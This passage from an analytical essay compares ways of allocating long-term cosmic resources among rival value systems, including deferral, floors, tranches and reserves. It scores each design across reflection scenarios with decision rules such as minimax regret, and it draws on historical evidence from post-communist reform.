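An option reserve works like a small final tranche. Suppose a designer adds a 10% reserve to full deferral and opens it some time after releasing the other 90%. If reflection goes wrong but people discover the error before opening the reserve, the score rises from 0 to 0.1. The other three scores stay the same.

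A combined design could give D and E floors of 10% each, release 70% in two equal tranches after periods of reflection, and keep 10% as an option reserve to open last. In the first row below, a break comes between the two tranches, and people find an error in the first tranche before releasing the second. In the second row, a break comes before either tranche, and people find the error only in time to save the reserve.

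| Combined design | Reflection succeeds | Reflection teaches nothing | Agreement breaks | Reflection goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous assumptions | 0.1 + 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.175 + 0.175 + 0.05 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Less generous assumptions | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 |

The combined design does at least as well as the 20% floors with a single later release in every scenario tested, on either set of assumptions. It would do worse if reflection succeeded only after the first of the two tranches, because D and E would split that tranche evenly, giving a score of 0.725 instead of 0.9.

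### Choosing between the designs

No design is best in every scenario, so the choice depends on how a designer deals with uncertainty. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) sets out the main approaches. Decision theorists agree that an option should be rejected if it is dominated, meaning that another option does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Among the remaining options, designers who trust their probabilities can choose the one with the highest average score. Those who don't can choose the one with the best worst case (maximin) or the smallest maximum regret (minimax regret). An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score available in that scenario.

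The next table applies these rules under the generous assumptions. The optimistic odds are 60% for success, 20% for learning nothing, and 10% each for a break and an error. The equal odds are 25% for each of the four outcomes.

| Design | Average at optimistic odds | Average at equal odds | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full deferral | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.55 |
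| 20% in floors, 80% in trust | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Three equal tranches | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Combined design | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The combined design has the best average at both sets of odds and the smallest maximum regret. But if breaks always come early and nobody finds an error, it scores the same as the 20% floors. In that case, full deferral has the best average at optimistic odds, and full commitment has the best at equal odds. This agrees with the earlier V(*c*) model, in which a mixture needed a special advantage to beat both extremes on average.

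Minimax regret can favour a mixture even without such an advantage. Manski considers a planner choosing between two medical treatments, A and B, when the only information about each is a range of possible results. The planner can give some patients one treatment and the rest the other. To minimise the largest regret, the fraction who get B should be

(B's best − A's worst) / [(B's best − A's worst) + (A's best − B's worst)]

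If option A is to hold a galaxy, which could score anything from 0 to 1, and option B is to commit it, which always scores 0.5, the formula gives the fraction of galaxies to commit as 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or half. That split has a maximum regret of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for holding or committing all of them. If better security guaranteed a held galaxy a score of at least 0.3, the fraction to commit would fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%.

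The weakness of this rule is that a scenario can determine the answer whether its probability is 1% or 50%. A designer with good evidence about the odds should use that evidence. Maximin is even more sensitive to unlikely disasters, and would choose full commitment no matter how reliable reflection was, as long as reflection could conceivably fail. None of the rules can deal with scenarios that nobody has listed, such as one in which both D and E are wrong.

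### What the scores leave out

The most important omission is that full deferral gives the satiable systems, A, B and C, nothing if the agreement breaks. Giving them 1% each at the start would fully satisfy three of the five value systems whatever happened to the rest, and would lower full deferral's average score at optimistic odds only from 0.70 to about 0.68. No other change considered here achieves as much for such a small loss in score, and a designer could add it to any of the schemes.

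Impatient value systems would also rank the designs differently. If D discounted the future at 3% a year, it would value its 10% floor now more than another 80% in a century. Full deferral would be worth at most about 0.05 to D, a tenth of the value of full commitment.

Early shares could make the agreement more secure (see the section on holding back resources). At optimistic odds, the 20% floors average 0.04 less than full deferral. They would make up the difference if they cut the chance of a break from 10% to 5% and reflection succeeded in every case where they prevented a break.

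Enforcement can do harm that the scores leave out. In a thought experiment from Forethought, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% worse at all future times. The harm would clearly exceed the benefit. A nightwatchman in every settled star system might involve a similar trade-off. If surveillance made every galaxy 5% less valuable, a custodian who prevented all breaks would be worth having under full deferral only if the chance of a break without one was above 5%. Designs that hold back less gain less from such a custodian, although early shares need some protection too.

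Complexity also increases the risk of failure. The combined design beats full deferral by 0.04 at optimistic odds, but it would lose this advantage if disputes over its extra rules turned 5% of all cases from successes into early breaks. The reserve is the easiest part to remove. Adding its 10% to the last tranche would leave all four scores unchanged under the generous assumptions, and would lower the score by 0.1 only if people discovered an error after the last tranche but before the reserve would have opened.

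Giving the wrong system a smaller share does little to protect against threats. If reflection succeeds, that system holds 50% of resources under full commitment, 17% with three tranches and 10% in the combined design. But if misusing 1% of the universe could cancel all the good in the rest, as in the earlier example, even a 10% share is far more than enough. Limits on what holders may do with their resources matter more than the size of their shares. Such limits are hard to agree on, and Forethought is not sure that rival groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

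Finally, the scores assume that D and E can't find a way of using resources that is valuable to both. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes deep ecologists, who want nature left alone, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If they fight, each side can expect a value of 50. If they agree to reduce suffering in the ways that disturb nature least, each gets 60 for certain. If D and E could do as well, full commitment would score 0.6 in every scenario, and the case for waiting would be weaker. Such compromises will probably be rare between linear value systems.

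### Do mixtures combine the faults of both extremes?

A critic could say that a mixture commits some resources before anyone knows enough and leaves the rest for people to fight over. The 20% floors have both faults. If reflection succeeds, 10% of all resources have already gone to the wrong system, and if the agreement breaks, seizers take 80%.

However, each fault is smaller than under the corresponding extreme. Full commitment gives the wrong system 50%, and full deferral leaves 100% to seizers. Manski makes the same point about dividing patients between two treatments, where the planner makes both kinds of error but limits the size of each. A mixture can be worse than both extremes only if combining them creates further harm.

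There is historical evidence that this can happen. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) compared formerly communist countries by how far they had freed prices and trade and opened their economies to private business. The countries that stopped partway had lost the most output by 1994.

| Extent of reform | Average output in 1994 as a share of 1989 |
|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% |
| High intermediate | 65% |
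| Low intermediate | 57% |
| Slow | 72% |

Hellman found that the early winners from post-communist reform were a more serious obstacle to it than the losers, such as the unemployed and pensioners, whom economists had expected to resist. Voters did remove reforming governments in several countries, but the reforms mostly survived. Among the winners, managers who had become owners stripped their companies' assets, bankers opposed efforts to stabilise the economy because they profited from distorted financial markets, and local officials kept competitors out. These groups wanted to stop reform halfway, where their profits were highest, rather than return to communism.

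Partial reform may not have caused the larger losses, since countries in deeper trouble may also have found it harder to complete their reforms. But the output figures are still a serious reason to doubt that early shares would secure loyalty. The 20% floors could give their holders the means and the motive to block later releases. If this raised the chance of a break from 10% to more than 30%, and lowered the chance of success by the same amount, the mixture would score below both extremes at the optimistic odds.

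*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) also supports gradual change, using a model of large economic reforms whose results nobody can predict. It finds that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that governments should order the steps so that each builds support for the next. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty may be an example of an easier start. According to Forethought, it provided for a review after 30 years partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be to them, and this arguably made the treaty possible.

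The two accounts are compatible because early winners support the next step if it benefits them and resist it if it threatens what they have. The bankers' profits depended on distortions that further reform would remove. The holder of a floor share would be in a similar position if it could use undivided galaxies for free until their release. If it could use only its own share and expected to receive more at the next release, it would have little reason to delay it. So a mixture is likely to be worse than both extremes mainly when those who gain from the first step would gain even more by preventing the second.

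### A checklist for judging a proposed scheme

1. Calculate what each value system receives if reflection succeeds, teaches nothing or goes wrong, and if the agreement breaks. Repeat the calculation with an early break and an error that nobody finds.
2. Check that the satiable systems get what they need at the start.
3. Identify who would gain if releases stopped after the first one, and whether they could stop them.
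4. Find out who looks for mistakes between releases, and how much they could still change or recover.
5. Check whether the custodian, or anyone with an early share, could seize the rest.
6. Read the terms for what happens if nobody agrees, and ask who would prefer that outcome to a fair decision.
7. Consider the worst thing a holder could do with 1% of the resources, and what would prevent it.
8. Remove each part of the scheme in turn and recalculate. If the results hardly change, leave that part out.
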